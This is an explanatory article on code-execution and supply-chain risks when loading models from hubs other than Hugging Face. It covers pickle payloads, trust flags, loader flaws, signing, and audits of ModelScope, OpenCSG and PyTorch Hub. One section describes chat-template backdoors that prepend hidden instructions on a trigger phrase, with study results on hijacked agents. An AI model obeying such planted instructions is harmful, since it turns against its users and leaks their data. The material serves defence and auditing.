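# Sandboxing and publisher verification on AI model hosting platforms other than Hugging Face

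## How loading a downloaded model can run someone else's code

A model hosting platform, or hub, stores trained AI models and distributes them to other people. The account that uploads a model is its publisher. Hugging Face is the largest hub, but developers also download models from ModelScope, PyTorch Hub, Ollama, Civitai, Kaggle and cloud companies' catalogues. In September 2026 the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, as Huang (2026) announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. Users who would rather not depend on a chip supplier's platform now have one more reason to know what protections the alternatives enforce.

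Most model downloads contain more than the large table of numbers that makes up the model, and some of the extra material is program code. When this code runs on the user's machine, it can usually access whatever the user can, including documents, saved passwords, cloud credentials and the company network. The damage it can do depends largely on whether it runs in a sandbox and whether anyone has verified who published it.

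### From upload to a running model

Suppose a university group trains a language model of a new design and uploads it to a hosting platform. The group is the publisher, and the folder it uploads is called a repository. The repository holds the weights (the numbers that training produced), a configuration file that describes the model's shape, a tokenizer that splits text into the units the model reads, and perhaps some Python files. The platform stores the repository under a name such as `account/model`, where `account` is the namespace. Some platforms also scan the files for malicious code.

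A user then requests the model by name, and software on the user's side, called the loader, handles the request. The loader is often Transformers, a Python library that Hugging Face maintains. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, Transformers uses the configuration to build a model with random weights, then reads the trained weights and replaces the random ones with them.

Many users want a copy of the model small enough to fit on a laptop. Someone, often a volunteer with no tie to the group that released the model, compresses the weights and packs them with the settings into a single GGUF file, which Ollama, llama.cpp and LM Studio can open. Anyone who uses that file is trusting whoever made it as well as the original group.

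### Pickle files

Pickle is Python's built-in storage format, and PyTorch, the most common toolkit for building models, has traditionally used it for weights. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out to rebuild the stored object. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* identifies GLOBAL, STACK_GLOBAL and REDUCE as the dangerous instructions. The first two import a function by name, and REDUCE calls it with arguments taken from the file.

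A pickle can only refer to functions that the user's machine already has, not carry new ones. This limit gives little protection, because Python includes exec, a function that runs any text as a program. An attacker can name exec in the pickle and supply a program as text, which Python runs as soon as the loader opens the file.

Hugging Face demonstrates this by adding a harmless instruction, which prints a message, to a pickle that holds one line of text. When someone opens the pickle, the message appears and then the text loads intact. A model altered this way can load and work normally while less noticeable code runs alongside it.

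Safetensors, a newer format, removes the problem for weights because it holds only numbers and their description, with no instructions to run. Transformers loads it by default when the repository includes it. The format does not protect against Python files in the same repository.

### Custom code and the trust flag

The Transformers library contains the code for many established designs, so a model that uses one of them needs only a configuration file alongside the weights. But if the university group has invented its own way of encoding word order, the library has no code for that calculation, and a configuration file can't supply it. The publisher therefore ships Python files with the weights. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) points out that without these files, every user would have to rebuild the architecture by hand.

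By default the loader refuses to run such files. It stops with an error and asks the user to set a trust flag, which in Transformers is trust_remote_code. Two lines are enough:

```py
from transformers import AutoModel
model = AutoModel.from_pretrained("account/model", trust_remote_code=True)
```

The second line downloads the repository's Python files and runs them with the user's full privileges. The example is harmless if the files are harmless, but the user can't tell whether they are from the two lines alone. Siddiq and colleagues, who read some 600 developer discussions, found that many users mistake the flag for permission to read metadata. Publishers can add to the confusion. When ambrosemcduffy, a user with sensitive in-house data, asked in *How to use this without trust_code=True?*, the reply was that the flag discloses no data and is necessary only because the model's code has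 not yet been added to Transformers. That is a fair description of an honest publisher's code, but the same flag would let a dishonest publisher's code read the data and send it away.

Reading the files before setting the flag helps, but the publisher can change them afterwards. Hugging Face advises users to pin the model by adding a revision's identifier to the request, so that the loader fetches only that version.

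### Flaws in the loader itself

A trust flag protects the user only if the loader enforces it. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes several flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, which has about 7 million downloads a month. Diffusers checked for custom code before loading the files, but the two steps did not always examine the same thing. A crafted repository could therefore pass the check and run its code even with the flag switched off. Hugging Face released the corrected version, 0.38.0, on 30 April 2026. In June, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5241 python-transformers* (2026) recorded a flaw in Transformers that also overrode the user's setting.

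Avoiding pickle files, or restricting what they can do, does not remove this risk, because the loader itself can have bugs. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found three libraries that could execute code an attacker had placed in a model's metadata. The developers, including Nvidia and Salesforce, had fixed all three by the end of July 2025, according to TechRadar's *Python libraries used in top AI and ML tools hacked*. PyTorch's weights_only setting restricts what a pickle can do, but Cherny (2026) reports a way past it in *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise*.

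### Chat templates

A chat model reads one continuous text in which markers separate the user's words from the model's. The chat template is the small program that turns a conversation into that text. In a GGUF file, it is stored in the metadata and usually written in Jinja2, a language with conditions and loops. It runs every time the user sends a message, before the model reads it.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, show how an attacker can use this without touching the weights. Write m for the conversation, T(m) for the text that the original template produces, τ for a trigger phrase and π for a hidden instruction. The altered template T′ behaves as follows:

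- T′(m) = π placed before T(m), if the user's latest message contains τ
- T′(m) = T(m) in every other case

The change takes fewer than ten lines of Jinja2. It places the hidden instruction at the top of the model's input, before the operator's system prompt, where models give instructions high priority.

Fogel and colleagues tested eighteen models and found that the trigger cut average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15%. Without it, they measured no loss. They also used the AgentDojo benchmark to test agents, which are models that use tools to act on a user's behalf. With the trigger present, the hidden instruction succeeded in 69% of cases with GPT-OSS-20B, 61% with Mistral-8B and 19% with Qwen3-8B, compared with less than 1% without it. In a separate demonstration, a web-browsing agent silently sent out a user's payment details. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a simpler attack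 using the same vulnerability, which inserts an instruction before the user's query or the system prompt.

An older flaw in llama-cpp-python, a loader for GGUF files, let templates run arbitrary Python. Restricting the template engine fixed it. The attack by Fogel and colleagues still works on a patched loader because it uses the template to add text to the conversation, which templates are designed to do.

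### Four safeguards

A sandbox is an environment that isolates running code from the rest of the machine, its secrets and the network. It works against pickle payloads, custom code and many loader flaws because it does not rely on detecting the attack. The code still runs, but there is nothing worth stealing within its reach and no way to send data out. How well this works depends on what the user leaves inside the sandbox and how hard the sandbox is to escape. A sandbox does not stop a hidden instruction in a chat template, which acts through the model's answers. If the model runs as an agent, a sandbox can limit which files and sites the instruction reaches, but an agent that needs payment details for its work will have them inside the sandbox.

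Scanning is the automatic inspection of uploaded files for known signs of malicious code. It works best on pickle files, because a scanner can list the functions a pickle imports without loading the file. Even then, the scanner must distinguish harmful code from harmless code, because code inside weights is not always malicious, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes. Custom code is harder to scan because legitimate Python files also read from disk and use the network, and a file that exploits an unknown loader flaw may match no known sign. Malware scanners do not look for hidden instructions in templates. Comparing a template with the original publisher's version would expose added lines, but Fogel and colleagues warn that it would also flag the many organisations that customise templates for good reasons.

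Publisher verification checks that an account belongs to the person or organisation it names. It can expose an impostor, whichever of the four harms they intend. It does not examine the files, so a verified publisher can still upload a harmful one, through carelessness or malice.

Model signing attaches a cryptographic signature that shows who signed a set of files and whether those files have changed since. A signature that covers the whole repository reveals later changes to any file in it, including weights, Python files and templates. A file with a valid signature can still be malicious, and Hugging Face notes that signed uploads guarantee a file's origin but not its safety. For signing to help, the user or the loader must also check the signature and know whose to expect.

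### Three attack scenarios

Siddiq and colleagues distinguish three ways harmful files reach a user. In the simplest, a malicious copy, an attacker adds a payload to a good model and uploads the result under another account as an improved or compatible version.

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a May 2026 case in which a Hugging Face account called Open-OSS copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter almost word for word. The copy included instructions to run a script by hand, and on Windows the script fetched a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The attack did not involve the trust flag. The repository topped the platform's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these figures almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the accounts that liked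 the repository had names that followed two automatic patterns. Download counts are therefore poor evidence of who a publisher is. Publisher verification directly addresses this kind of impersonation, provided that users look for the badge.

An attacker can hijack a trusted publisher's account by stealing its password or access token, then upload a harmful version of a model to the genuine repository. The verification badge helps the attacker, because it is still displayed and still accurate. Pinning an earlier version protects users. Signing also helps if the stolen credentials do not give access to the signing key.

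Unit 42's *Model Namespace Reuse* shows that when a trusted publisher deletes its Hugging Face account, an attacker can register the abandoned name and recreate a model's old address. Software that identifies the model by name alone then downloads the attacker's files. The problem also affected the model catalogues of Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and Google's Vertex AI.

Tampering can also happen between publisher and user, whether in transit, on a mirror (a site that redistributes copies), or in the cache where a loader keeps earlier downloads. Inspecting the original repository won't reveal it, because the files there are unchanged. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) demonstrated a version of this on Vertex AI. An attacker could cause Google's upload software to place a customer's model in storage the attacker controlled, and then had about 2.5 seconds to swap the file before Google's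 service read it. Google completed its fix in April 2026. Users can detect this kind of tampering by checking a signature or a digest (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes), but they have to get the expected digest from a source the attacker doesn't control.

Attackers could also tamper with models through the platform's own machines. In July 2026 a malicious dataset ran code on one of Hugging Face's processing machines, and the intruder moved from there into several internal clusters. Hugging Face found no evidence of changes to public models, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

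### Hugging Face as the yardstick

Hugging Face has the most extensive safeguards of the five platforms that Siddiq and colleagues compared as of October 2025. It runs a malware scanner on every file at each upload (Hugging Face, *Malware Scanning*). It also checks for dangerous pickle imports and leaked secrets, and uses scanners from outside companies, including the malware analysis service VirusTotal, which it added in October 2025 (VirusTotal, 2025). Anyone can register an organisation under any name, but a verified badge marks those whose identity the company has confirmed, as a staff member explained in abdusahmbzuai's forum thread *Organization Verification*. Gaps in scanning and publisher verification vary across the five platforms, but all of them have a gap in sandboxing. Hugging Face does not sandbox the custom code that users load on their own machines, and Siddiq and colleagues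 found no comprehensive sandboxing of such code on the other four.

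## How to check what a platform enforces

In October 2025, Siddiq and colleagues found, largely by reading documentation, that none of the five platforms comprehensively sandboxed custom code. Anyone choosing or regulating a platform now needs to repeat the check, and the answer will depend on what evidence they accept.

### Evidence and how to record it

Documentation shows what the operator promises. The loader's source code shows what happens on the user's machine, but usually reveals little about the platform's own servers. A test shows only how the tested version behaved on the day of the test.

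These sources can disagree. Transformers normally asks for consent before it fetches a repository's Python files. But CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, reported in September 2026 that from version 4.57.0 to 5.16.1, one function copied a Python file into the user's cache before asking, and left it there even if the user refused. The file still could not run without consent, so Hugging Face rated the flaw 4.3 out of 10 and disputed a published score of 7.8. An auditor would have missed the problem by reading only the documentation, or by testing only version 4.56.2, where the consent check still came first.

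Tests need precautions. For *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues asked Hugging Face for permission before uploading files that exploited loader flaws. The experiments in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), a study of malicious models, ran only in isolated virtual machines that held no sensitive data. Auditors can answer most questions with a harmless file that prints a message.

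An auditor can give each answer one of four statuses:

| Status | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Enforced | A test showed the safeguard working |
| Documented | The operator describes the safeguard, but nobody has tested it |
| Not documented | The auditor searched named sources and found no mention of it |
| Absent | A test, the source code or the operator's written reply shows that it does not exist |

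Each entry also needs the date, the loader's version and the pages the auditor searched. Without the list of pages, a reader can't tell a thorough search that found nothing from a quick one.

An operator may scan uploads without publicising it, so missing documentation does not prove that a safeguard is absent. Siddiq and colleagues aimed not to infer more than they could verify. But their comparison table lists ModelScope's automated scanning as undocumented in one column and as nonexistent in another, and they conclude that the platforms other than Hugging Face "lack comparable safeguards". Digregorio and colleagues likewise found no documented security measures at TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub, then wrote that the two hubs do not scan files systematically. A cautious user should not rely on an undocumented safeguard, but a regulator needs proof before accusing a platform of having no scanner.

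### Eight questions

The order follows a model's path from the publisher's account to its removal.

1. Who may publish? The upload rules should show whether anyone can publish or whether someone reviews submissions first, as the maintainers of OpenMMLab, a collection of computer-vision models, do. To test this, open a new account and upload a harmless model. If it becomes public without review, record open upload as observed. If the upload fails, ask the operator why before recording a restriction, since the cause may be a technical fault.

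2. How does the platform check identity? A badge is useful evidence only if the operator explains what proof an account must supply to get one. If badges appear on the site but the criteria do not, record the badge as observed and the criteria as not documented. Check whether the loader displays the badge too, because a developer who requests a model by name in code may never see its web page. Ask also whether a stranger can register the name of a deleted account.

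3. Which formats does the platform accept? An operator may recommend safetensors and still accept pickle. Upload a harmless example of each format that can carry code, including a GGUF file with an altered chat template, and note whether the platform accepts it, warns about it or rejects it. Then change the file's ending and try again. When Digregorio and colleagues uploaded one malicious pickle to Hugging Face under several names, the pickle scanner recognised it with the endings .pkl, .pt, .h5 and .onnx. With .json, .skops or .keras, it reported that the file was not a pickle.

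4. What does the platform scan, and when? The names of the scanners are not enough. Record which file types each one inspects, whether it finishes before other people can download the file, and whether a bad result blocks the download or only adds a label. Check what a clean label means as well. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded two working exploits in Skops, a format for models built with the scikit-learn library. None of Hugging Face's four scanners supported that format, and the platform labelled both files "Safe". The correct entry for such a format is "not scanned".

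5. Does code from the repository run by default? The loader's source code gives the default, but it can change between versions. PyTorch's earlier documentation gives None as the default for trust_repo, its trust flag, while the documentation for PyTorch 2.14 gives "check". Test the version you intend to use with the flag off and a repository whose code writes a harmless marker file. If the marker appears, the flag has failed. If it does not, look up known flaws in that version, because a simple test will not trigger an unusual bypass. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-4372*, a crafted configuration file could make any Transformers version before 5.3.0 download and run an attacker's code. This worked even with trust_remote_code set to False, and TechRepublic's *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* describes demonstrations that reached cloud credentials. Upgrading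 to 5.3.0 was not enough to make the flag reliable, since Red Hat lists 5.5.0 as the version that fixed the other override.

6. Where does the code run? It may run on the user's machine, in a notebook that the platform hosts, or on a server that answers requests. Source code can often settle this. The PyTorch loader builds a link to a GitHub archive and runs the repository's Python file with a function called exec_module, which executes it inside the user's current Python process. For a hosted service, get permission to upload code that tries to read a dummy secret and contact a server you control. If the operator calls the service "isolated" without explaining from what, record the isolation as documented and its boundaries as not documented.

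7. Can users pin a version? A branch such as main, or a tag such as v3.3.0, is a label that the publisher can move to different files. Bandit's *B615*, a rule in a tool that checks Python code, therefore treats a download requested by either as unpinned. Red Dot Rocket's *Silent Injection* recommends the commit hash, an identifier calculated from the repository's contents. To test pinning, publish a harmless model, note its identifier, change a file and request the old identifier. PyTorch tells publishers to put models on a branch or tag, so check separately whether users can request an exact commit. If the platform shows version numbers but does not explain whether a publisher can replace the files behind them, record permanence as not documented.

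8. How does the platform remove malicious models? Look for a reporting address, a promised response time and a commitment to warn people who have already downloaded the model. An auditor should not publish malware to see what happens, but past cases can provide dates. The researchers behind *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* reported every real malware sample they found to Hugging Face's security team. Comparing the date of such a report with the date of removal gives a response time. If the operator has removed models before but has published no policy, record the policy as not documented, because past removals do not commit the operator to future ones.

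### Siddiq and colleagues as a worked example

Siddiq and colleagues started with a published list of fifteen popular hubs. They kept those that were open to the public, offered a practical way to list every repository, supported custom code, and had models that standard loaders such as Transformers or torch.hub could open. Five qualified: Hugging Face, ModelScope, OpenCSG, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub. These conditions suit a study of custom code, but they exclude hubs that supply GGUF files to a separate program, so the results can't be extended to Ollama.

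For each platform, researchers examined who may publish, which checks run automatically, what warnings users see, and whether the platform isolates running code. They read documentation, policies and security advisories, inspected source code where it was public, and compared several sources for each claim.

The study's finding on sandboxing covers only what the platforms provide, not sandboxes that users build for themselves. It also does not mean that isolation exists nowhere. In the discussions collected for the study, developers complained that restrictions, including sandboxing, on managed services such as Amazon SageMaker had stopped them from deploying models with custom code.

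### How many models include custom code

| Platform | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |

Hugging Face has the lowest share of repositories with custom code, but more than eleven times as many of them as ModelScope. The share is the chance that a model picked at random has custom code. The count matters more for staffing a review team.

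Both 100% figures result from how Siddiq and colleagues counted. They included every OpenMMLab repository because that platform has its own loading library. They also counted any repository with a hubconf.py file, which PyTorch Hub needs to load a model. The 26 repositories are a small part of what PyTorch Hub can reach, since Digregorio and colleagues note that its loader accepts any public GitHub repository.

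On the other three platforms, a repository counted if it had a "custom_code" tag or contained a Python file whose name suggested custom code, such as tokenizer.py or one beginning with "modeling_". This is a reasonable way to search more than two million repositories, but some of the models it finds may load without the file.

OpenCSG's figure needs particular care because the platform gained about four-fifths of its custom-code repositories in two months, with 1,013 in June 2024 and 3,863 in August. Siddiq and colleagues attribute the August peak to a bulk event, after a new feature let the platform copy repositories from other sites. The five counts add up to about 46,000 repositories, but this total may include the same model more than once. It will also have grown, given that Hugging Face alone gained 4,898 in April 2025.

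### Weaknesses in the code

The repositories contained 128,487 Python files, many of them old scripts or utilities that are not used to load a model. Siddiq and colleagues started from the files that a loader opens first and traced which functions and modules those files could call, directly or indirectly. This left 67,009 files that could run during loading. Python programs can choose what to import at runtime, so the trace may have missed some files.

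They then applied four tools. Bandit looks for risky habits in Python code. Semgrep matches code against patterns, some about security and some not. CodeQL follows data through a program to find, for example, places where outside input reaches a dangerous function. YARA searches files for known sequences of text or bytes, and the researchers gave it 7,657 rules from 25 public collections. The table shows the share of each platform's custom-code repositories in which a tool found something:

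| Platform | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL | YARA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hugging Face | 7.70% | 4.60% | 5.16% | 6.98% |
| OpenCSG | 31.92% | 4.54% | 0.50% | 0.39% |
| ModelScope | 6.73% | 15.94% | 5.04% | 6.26% |
| OpenMMLab | 75.00% | 12.50% | 0% | 75.00% |
| PyTorch Hub | 46.15% | 38.46% | 0% | 11.53% |

OpenCSG looks almost five times as bad as ModelScope by Bandit's count, but ModelScope looks more than three times as bad as OpenCSG by Semgrep's. The most common findings make clear that neither ranking shows which platform is safer.

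About 73% of Bandit's findings on OpenCSG were assert statements, which stop a program when a condition is false. Bandit rates these as low severity. The most common high-severity finding, starting a process through the system's command shell, accounted for 35 findings, or 0.18%.

The Semgrep rule that matched most often on Hugging Face, OpenCSG and ModelScope was one the researchers list as "numpy in pytorch". It accounted for 43% of matches on ModelScope. The rule appears to be Trail of Bits' *numpy-in-pytorch-modules*, which is categorized under performance rather than security and advises against mixing two number-handling libraries because it is inefficient.

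CodeQL's results are even more lopsided, with a single query producing more than 95% of its alerts on each of the three large platforms, including 34,132 on Hugging Face. The query looks for code that compares secrets in a way whose timing could help an attacker guess them. One possible explanation is that "token" usually means a piece of text in language-model code but often means a password-like secret elsewhere, and a tool that relies on variable names could confuse the two.

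JT, a format for 3D engineering drawings, accounted for 83% of YARA matches on Hugging Face, 61% on OpenCSG and 86% on ModelScope. Britain's National Archives identifies JT files by the word "Version" followed a few characters later by "JT". If the YARA rule is equally short, ordinary files could trigger it by chance. Other common rules matched references to virtual machines. Malware sometimes checks for virtual machines to avoid being studied, but legitimate software refers to them too. Siddiq and colleagues acknowledge in their results that such matches do not confirm malicious behaviour, although they call them malicious code in their conclusion.

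Semgrep's findings that deserve attention include 1,737 cases of unsafe deserialization on Hugging Face, mostly code that opens pickle files, and 517 cases where code could run text as a program. These are weaknesses, or mistakes that an attacker might exploit, and an honest publisher's file can contain them. Malware is code written to do harm, and Bandit can miss it. For example, a file written to steal passwords may trigger no warning because it uses only ordinary functions for reading files and sending data.

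The researchers also tried four malicious-content scanners: ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit. None reported anything in the code that could run during loading. This is weak evidence that the code is clean, because these tools mainly inspect stored model files, not the accompanying Python code. A platform could therefore run all four on every upload and still leave custom code largely unexamined.

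Siddiq and colleagues call their results a lower bound on exposure. The results do leave out code their trace missed, but they also include false alarms, which inflate the count. They cite an earlier measurement that put Bandit's precision at about 91%. Even a correct Bandit finding may flag nothing more serious than an assert statement.

### What developers misunderstand about the trust flag

To learn how developers understand the trust flag, the researchers searched forums, GitHub and Stack Overflow for trust_remote_code and trust_repo. They kept 612 relevant discussions, 519 of them GitHub issues or proposed code changes. Two researchers judged relevance separately and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.50 (1 is perfect agreement), so a senior colleague resolved their disagreements. These discussions can show which misunderstandings exist, but not how common they are among all users.

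Some developers mistook the flag for permission to read metadata. Some also confused it with pinning, believing that choosing a revision granted trust or that granting trust fixed the revision. Others assumed that the flag worked the same way in every model and library. Some high-level tools did not pass the flag on to the loader, which caused model failures that were hard to trace. In many posts, developers did not know which files would run or whether anything would isolate them.

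Reassuring names can also mislead users. Digregorio and colleagues asked 53 people who had loaded or shared models to rate their comfort with short pieces of code from 1 to 10. Changing Keras's safe_mode setting from False to True raised the average rating from 4.5 to 7.8, and the number worried about unwanted code fell from 44 to 8. The researchers had found several ways to run code with safe_mode on. Google's security team told them it would not treat the setting as a security boundary, though the Keras developers fixed the flaws. Of the 53 participants, 39 said that built-in scanners on a hub would make them more comfortable loading its models. The sample was small and came from social media and direct contacts.

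## ModelScope, OpenCSG, PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab

ModelScope and OpenCSG are Chinese hubs that work much like Hugging Face: people open an account, create a repository and upload files. PyTorch Hub works differently, because publishers keep their code on GitHub and the PyTorch loader fetches it from there. OpenMMLab is a set of computer-vision projects whose maintainers decide what goes in. Siddiq and colleagues recorded the following safeguards as of October 2025:

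| | ModelScope | OpenCSG | PyTorch Hub | OpenMMLab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can publish | Any user | Any user | Any user | Contributors whose changes the maintainers approve |
| What users rely on | Their own judgement | The community | Their own answer to a trust prompt | The maintainers' review |
| Malware scanning | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
| Warning about custom code | After download | Not documented | Trust prompt and written warnings | Not documented |

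Their comparison did not cover how platforms remove malicious models, so the last of the eight audit questions remains open for all four.

### ModelScope

In October 2025, any user could upload a model to ModelScope, Alibaba's hub, and Siddiq and colleagues found no check on who the publisher was. According to ModelScope's API description, programs can use the public API to filter models by task, library, model type, tag, licence and deployment method, but not by publisher verification or scan result. A company that wants its software to download only from publishers it knows could search by owner and keep its own list of approved accounts.

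ModelScope may hold more information about its publishers' identities than it displays. China's Cybersecurity Law requires services that let people publish information to collect their users' real identities. These records help police trace an attacker afterwards, but a downloader who sees only a username can't tell who the publisher is. It is unclear whether ModelScope certifies organisations and displays the result. An auditor could find out by applying for an organisation account, noting what proof the site requires, and viewing the account's page while logged out.

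The API description gives PyTorch and safetensors as examples of libraries to filter by, so the site probably hosts pickle files. As of October 2025, the site had no documented scanner for malicious ones.

The warning about custom code appears only after the model has been downloaded. In *ModelScope从modelhub直接下载的模型需要通过vllm部署的时候需要在什么地方设置?*, 防火防爆 (2024), a user of Alibaba Cloud's developer forum, was trying to run another account's compressed copy of GLM-4, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI, when the loader stopped with an error. The error message included advice to read the code and then set the trust flag. The user asked only where to set it, and the reply gave a command with the flag switched on but did not mention reading the code. A warning at this stage can still prevent harm because the code has not run yet, but the user has already chosen the model and mostly wants to get past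 the error.

ModelScope's own Python library leaves the trust flag off by default, with an exception. An article on NetEase, a Chinese news portal, goes through the code changes in version 1.37.1, released on 22 May 2026. In that version the library automatically trusts models from two accounts, iic and damo, names that Alibaba's research groups use. It decides as follows:

trusted = (the user switched the flag on) or (the model comes from iic or damo)

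Either condition is enough, so custom code from these accounts would run even if the user had set the flag to False. The same rule applies when the library builds a pipeline (a ready-made workflow around a model) or starts a training run. This is convenient for people who use Alibaba's models, but an attacker who hijacked either account could run code on machines whose owners had refused permission. Because this description of the changes comes from a third party, an auditor should confirm it with a harmless model. The auditor could also test whether a local folder named after one of the accounts passes the check, since one part of the library gives the check a folder path.

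Custom code runs on the user's machine, and ModelScope supplies no sandbox for it. ModelScope also runs user-made applications, called Studios, on its own servers. Its API returns the names of a Studio's secrets but not their values. The application still needs those values to work, so how well ModelScope isolates Studios from one another needs to be tested separately.

Users can choose a version when they download. According to Tessl, a site with reference documentation for software packages, the revision setting defaults to the latest version, so users who don't change it get the publisher's most recent upload. The example in the forum reply uses the label v1.1.8 to request a model, which fixes the contents only if the publisher cannot move that label to other files.

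### Flaws in ModelScope's client software

Security databases list three serious flaws in client software that ModelScope distributes for people to run on their own machines. Each has a CVE number, the standard public identifier. A malicious model could exploit any of them, but the advisories do not report a harmful model on the site or a break-in at the company.

| Flaw | Software | Affected versions | Fixed in | Severity (out of 10) |
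|---|---|---|---|---:|
| CVE-2025-51427 | ModelScope client | Before 1.27.0 | 1.27.0 | 7.3 |
| CVE-2025-50472 | ms-swift | Up to 2.6.1 | 3.0.0 | 9.8 |
| CVE-2026-84202 | ModelScope client | Up to 1.40.0 | No fix reported by 16 October 2026 | 8.7 |

GitLab's *CVE-2025-51427* (2026) describes a code-injection flaw, discovered in version 1.25.0, that let a model's configuration file make the client run an attacker's code. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-51427* (2026) reports that the identifier was reserved on 16 June 2025 but the entry was not published until 19 May 2026. An organisation that relied on published CVE entries would have found nothing about this flaw during those eleven months.

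The flaw in ms-swift, ModelScope's toolkit for adapting existing models, affects people who train models. The toolkit reads checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model in training. *CVE-2025-50472* (2025), from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, explains that an attacker could place a harmful pickle in a hidden file inside a checkpoint. Training then continues normally, so the user sees no sign of trouble. Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting ms-swift package* (2025) recommends upgrading to version 3.0.0 or later.

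The newest of the three is the most pressing because users may have no fixed version to install. OSV's *ModelScope through 1.40.0 Unsafe YAML Deserialization in Model Config Loading* (2026), published on 1 September, reports that the client read YAML configuration files with a method that can also create Python objects, which let a crafted file run code. The entry links to code for speech synthesis and for models that combine images and text, so the flaw may not affect every model. HOL's page of the same title (2026) listed no fix when HOL last checked its sources on 16 October.

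The severity scores are a poor guide to which flaw to fix first. All three flaws let an attacker run code, but the 7.3 for CVE-2025-51427 is based on an assumed low impact on the victim's data and systems. VulnCheck's advisory rates CVE-2026-84202 at 8.7, based on an assumed high impact and a newer scoring system. An organisation can set priorities better by checking which of the programs it runs and whether a fix exists.

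Choosing safetensors weights does not protect against any of these flaws, because the attack uses a configuration or metadata file. The entries on the two client flaws do not mention the trust flag, so leaving it off may not help. Using the client only to download files and opening them with other software should avoid both client flaws, although that software may have flaws of its own.

### OpenCSG

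To publish a model on OpenCSG, a logged-in user chooses an owner, a name and a licence, and decides whether the model will be public, according to OpenCSG's *创建模型仓库* ("Create a model repository"). The owner is the user's own account by default, but can also be an organisation. These steps include no identity check or scan. Publishers can also upload through Git.

Siddiq and colleagues describe OpenCSG's approach as community trust, meaning that the platform publishes guidelines, can moderate content, and otherwise relies on its users. This can work for popular models, which many people try and some inspect, but it offers little protection against models that nobody has looked at, and OpenCSG has added thousands of repositories in bulk.

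No documented warning about custom code on OpenCSG was found either. Transformers still refuses to run an OpenCSG model's custom code by default, because that check is part of the loader and does not depend on where the files came from. If the user sets the trust flag, the code runs on their machine without a sandbox. An auditor would need to test whether OpenCSG's own download tools accept a Git commit hash for pinning.

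OpenCSG's August 2024 peak came from bulk mirroring, the automatic copying of outside repositories, which began with version 0.7.0 of its software. OpenCSG added only 4 new custom-code repositories in July and 3 in September. Siddiq and colleagues attribute these low counts to infrastructure work, including a move to a new storage system in September. Copying in batches would produce the same pattern without any freeze on uploads.

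Mirroring makes it harder to tell where a model came from. Suppose a research institute publishes a model on Hugging Face under a verified account, and OpenCSG copies it. The copy may carry the institute's name, but the institute did not upload it and may not know it exists. The verified badge and scan results on Hugging Face apply to the original page, so anyone who downloads the copy has to trust both the institute and OpenCSG.

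The downloader can check the copy by computing a digest of each file and comparing it with the original's digest. If OpenCSG copied the full Git history, the commit hashes should match too. This check works only while the original is available, and it shows only that the files are the same, so an exact copy of a malicious original would pass.

Mirroring also makes removal harder. If Hugging Face takes down a malicious model, or a publisher fixes a dangerous mistake, OpenCSG's copy stays available unchanged until OpenCSG acts. Automatic updates would solve this, but they would also let an attacker who hijacked the original account reach OpenCSG's users. An auditor could measure the delay by asking OpenCSG to mirror a harmless model, changing a file in the original, later deleting the repository, and recording when each change reaches the copy.

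Despite these problems, mirrors help people who cannot easily reach the original site, and they preserve models that would otherwise disappear. An old copy can be safer than the original address if the publisher has deleted its account and a stranger has registered the name.

### PyTorch Hub

To publish through PyTorch Hub, a developer adds a file called hubconf.py to a GitHub repository. The file defines one or more functions, known as entry points, that each return a model. A minimal version might look like this:

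```py
# hubconf.py in the GitHub repository account/detector
dependencies = ["torch"]

def small_detector(pretrained=True):
    from detector import build_model
    return build_model(pretrained)
```

A user then loads the model with one line:

```py
model = torch.hub.load("account/detector:v1.0", "small_detector")
```

PyTorch's *torch.hub* (2025) explains that the part after the colon names a tag or branch. Without it, the loader uses the main branch, or master if main does not exist. Before downloading anything, the loader checks whether the user trusts the repository. It also checks that the requested version belongs to that repository, because GitHub can serve a commit from someone else's copy under the original's address. Users can turn off this second check with the skip_validation setting.

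The loader then caches the code locally, runs hubconf.py and calls the chosen function, which usually fetches the weights. The commands torch.hub.list, which shows the available models, and torch.hub.help, which displays a model's description, also run the repository's code. Reading hubconf.py on GitHub is therefore a safer way to learn about a model before deciding whether to load it.

PyTorch Hub's loader accepts any public GitHub repository with a hubconf.py file, so a model can load through it without anyone at PyTorch having looked at it. PyTorch Hub also lists a collection of 26 repositories, in which Siddiq and colleagues found nothing from the three years up to September 2025. Delisting a malicious repository would not stop the loader from fetching it, so identity checks and removal depend on GitHub.

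#### The trust_repo setting

The user's decision to trust a repository goes through trust_repo, which has had four possible values:

| Value | What the loader does |
|---|---|
| "check" (the default since PyTorch 2.11) | Asks for confirmation unless the repository is on the user's trusted list |
| False | Asks for confirmation |
| True | Adds the repository to the trusted list and runs its code without asking |
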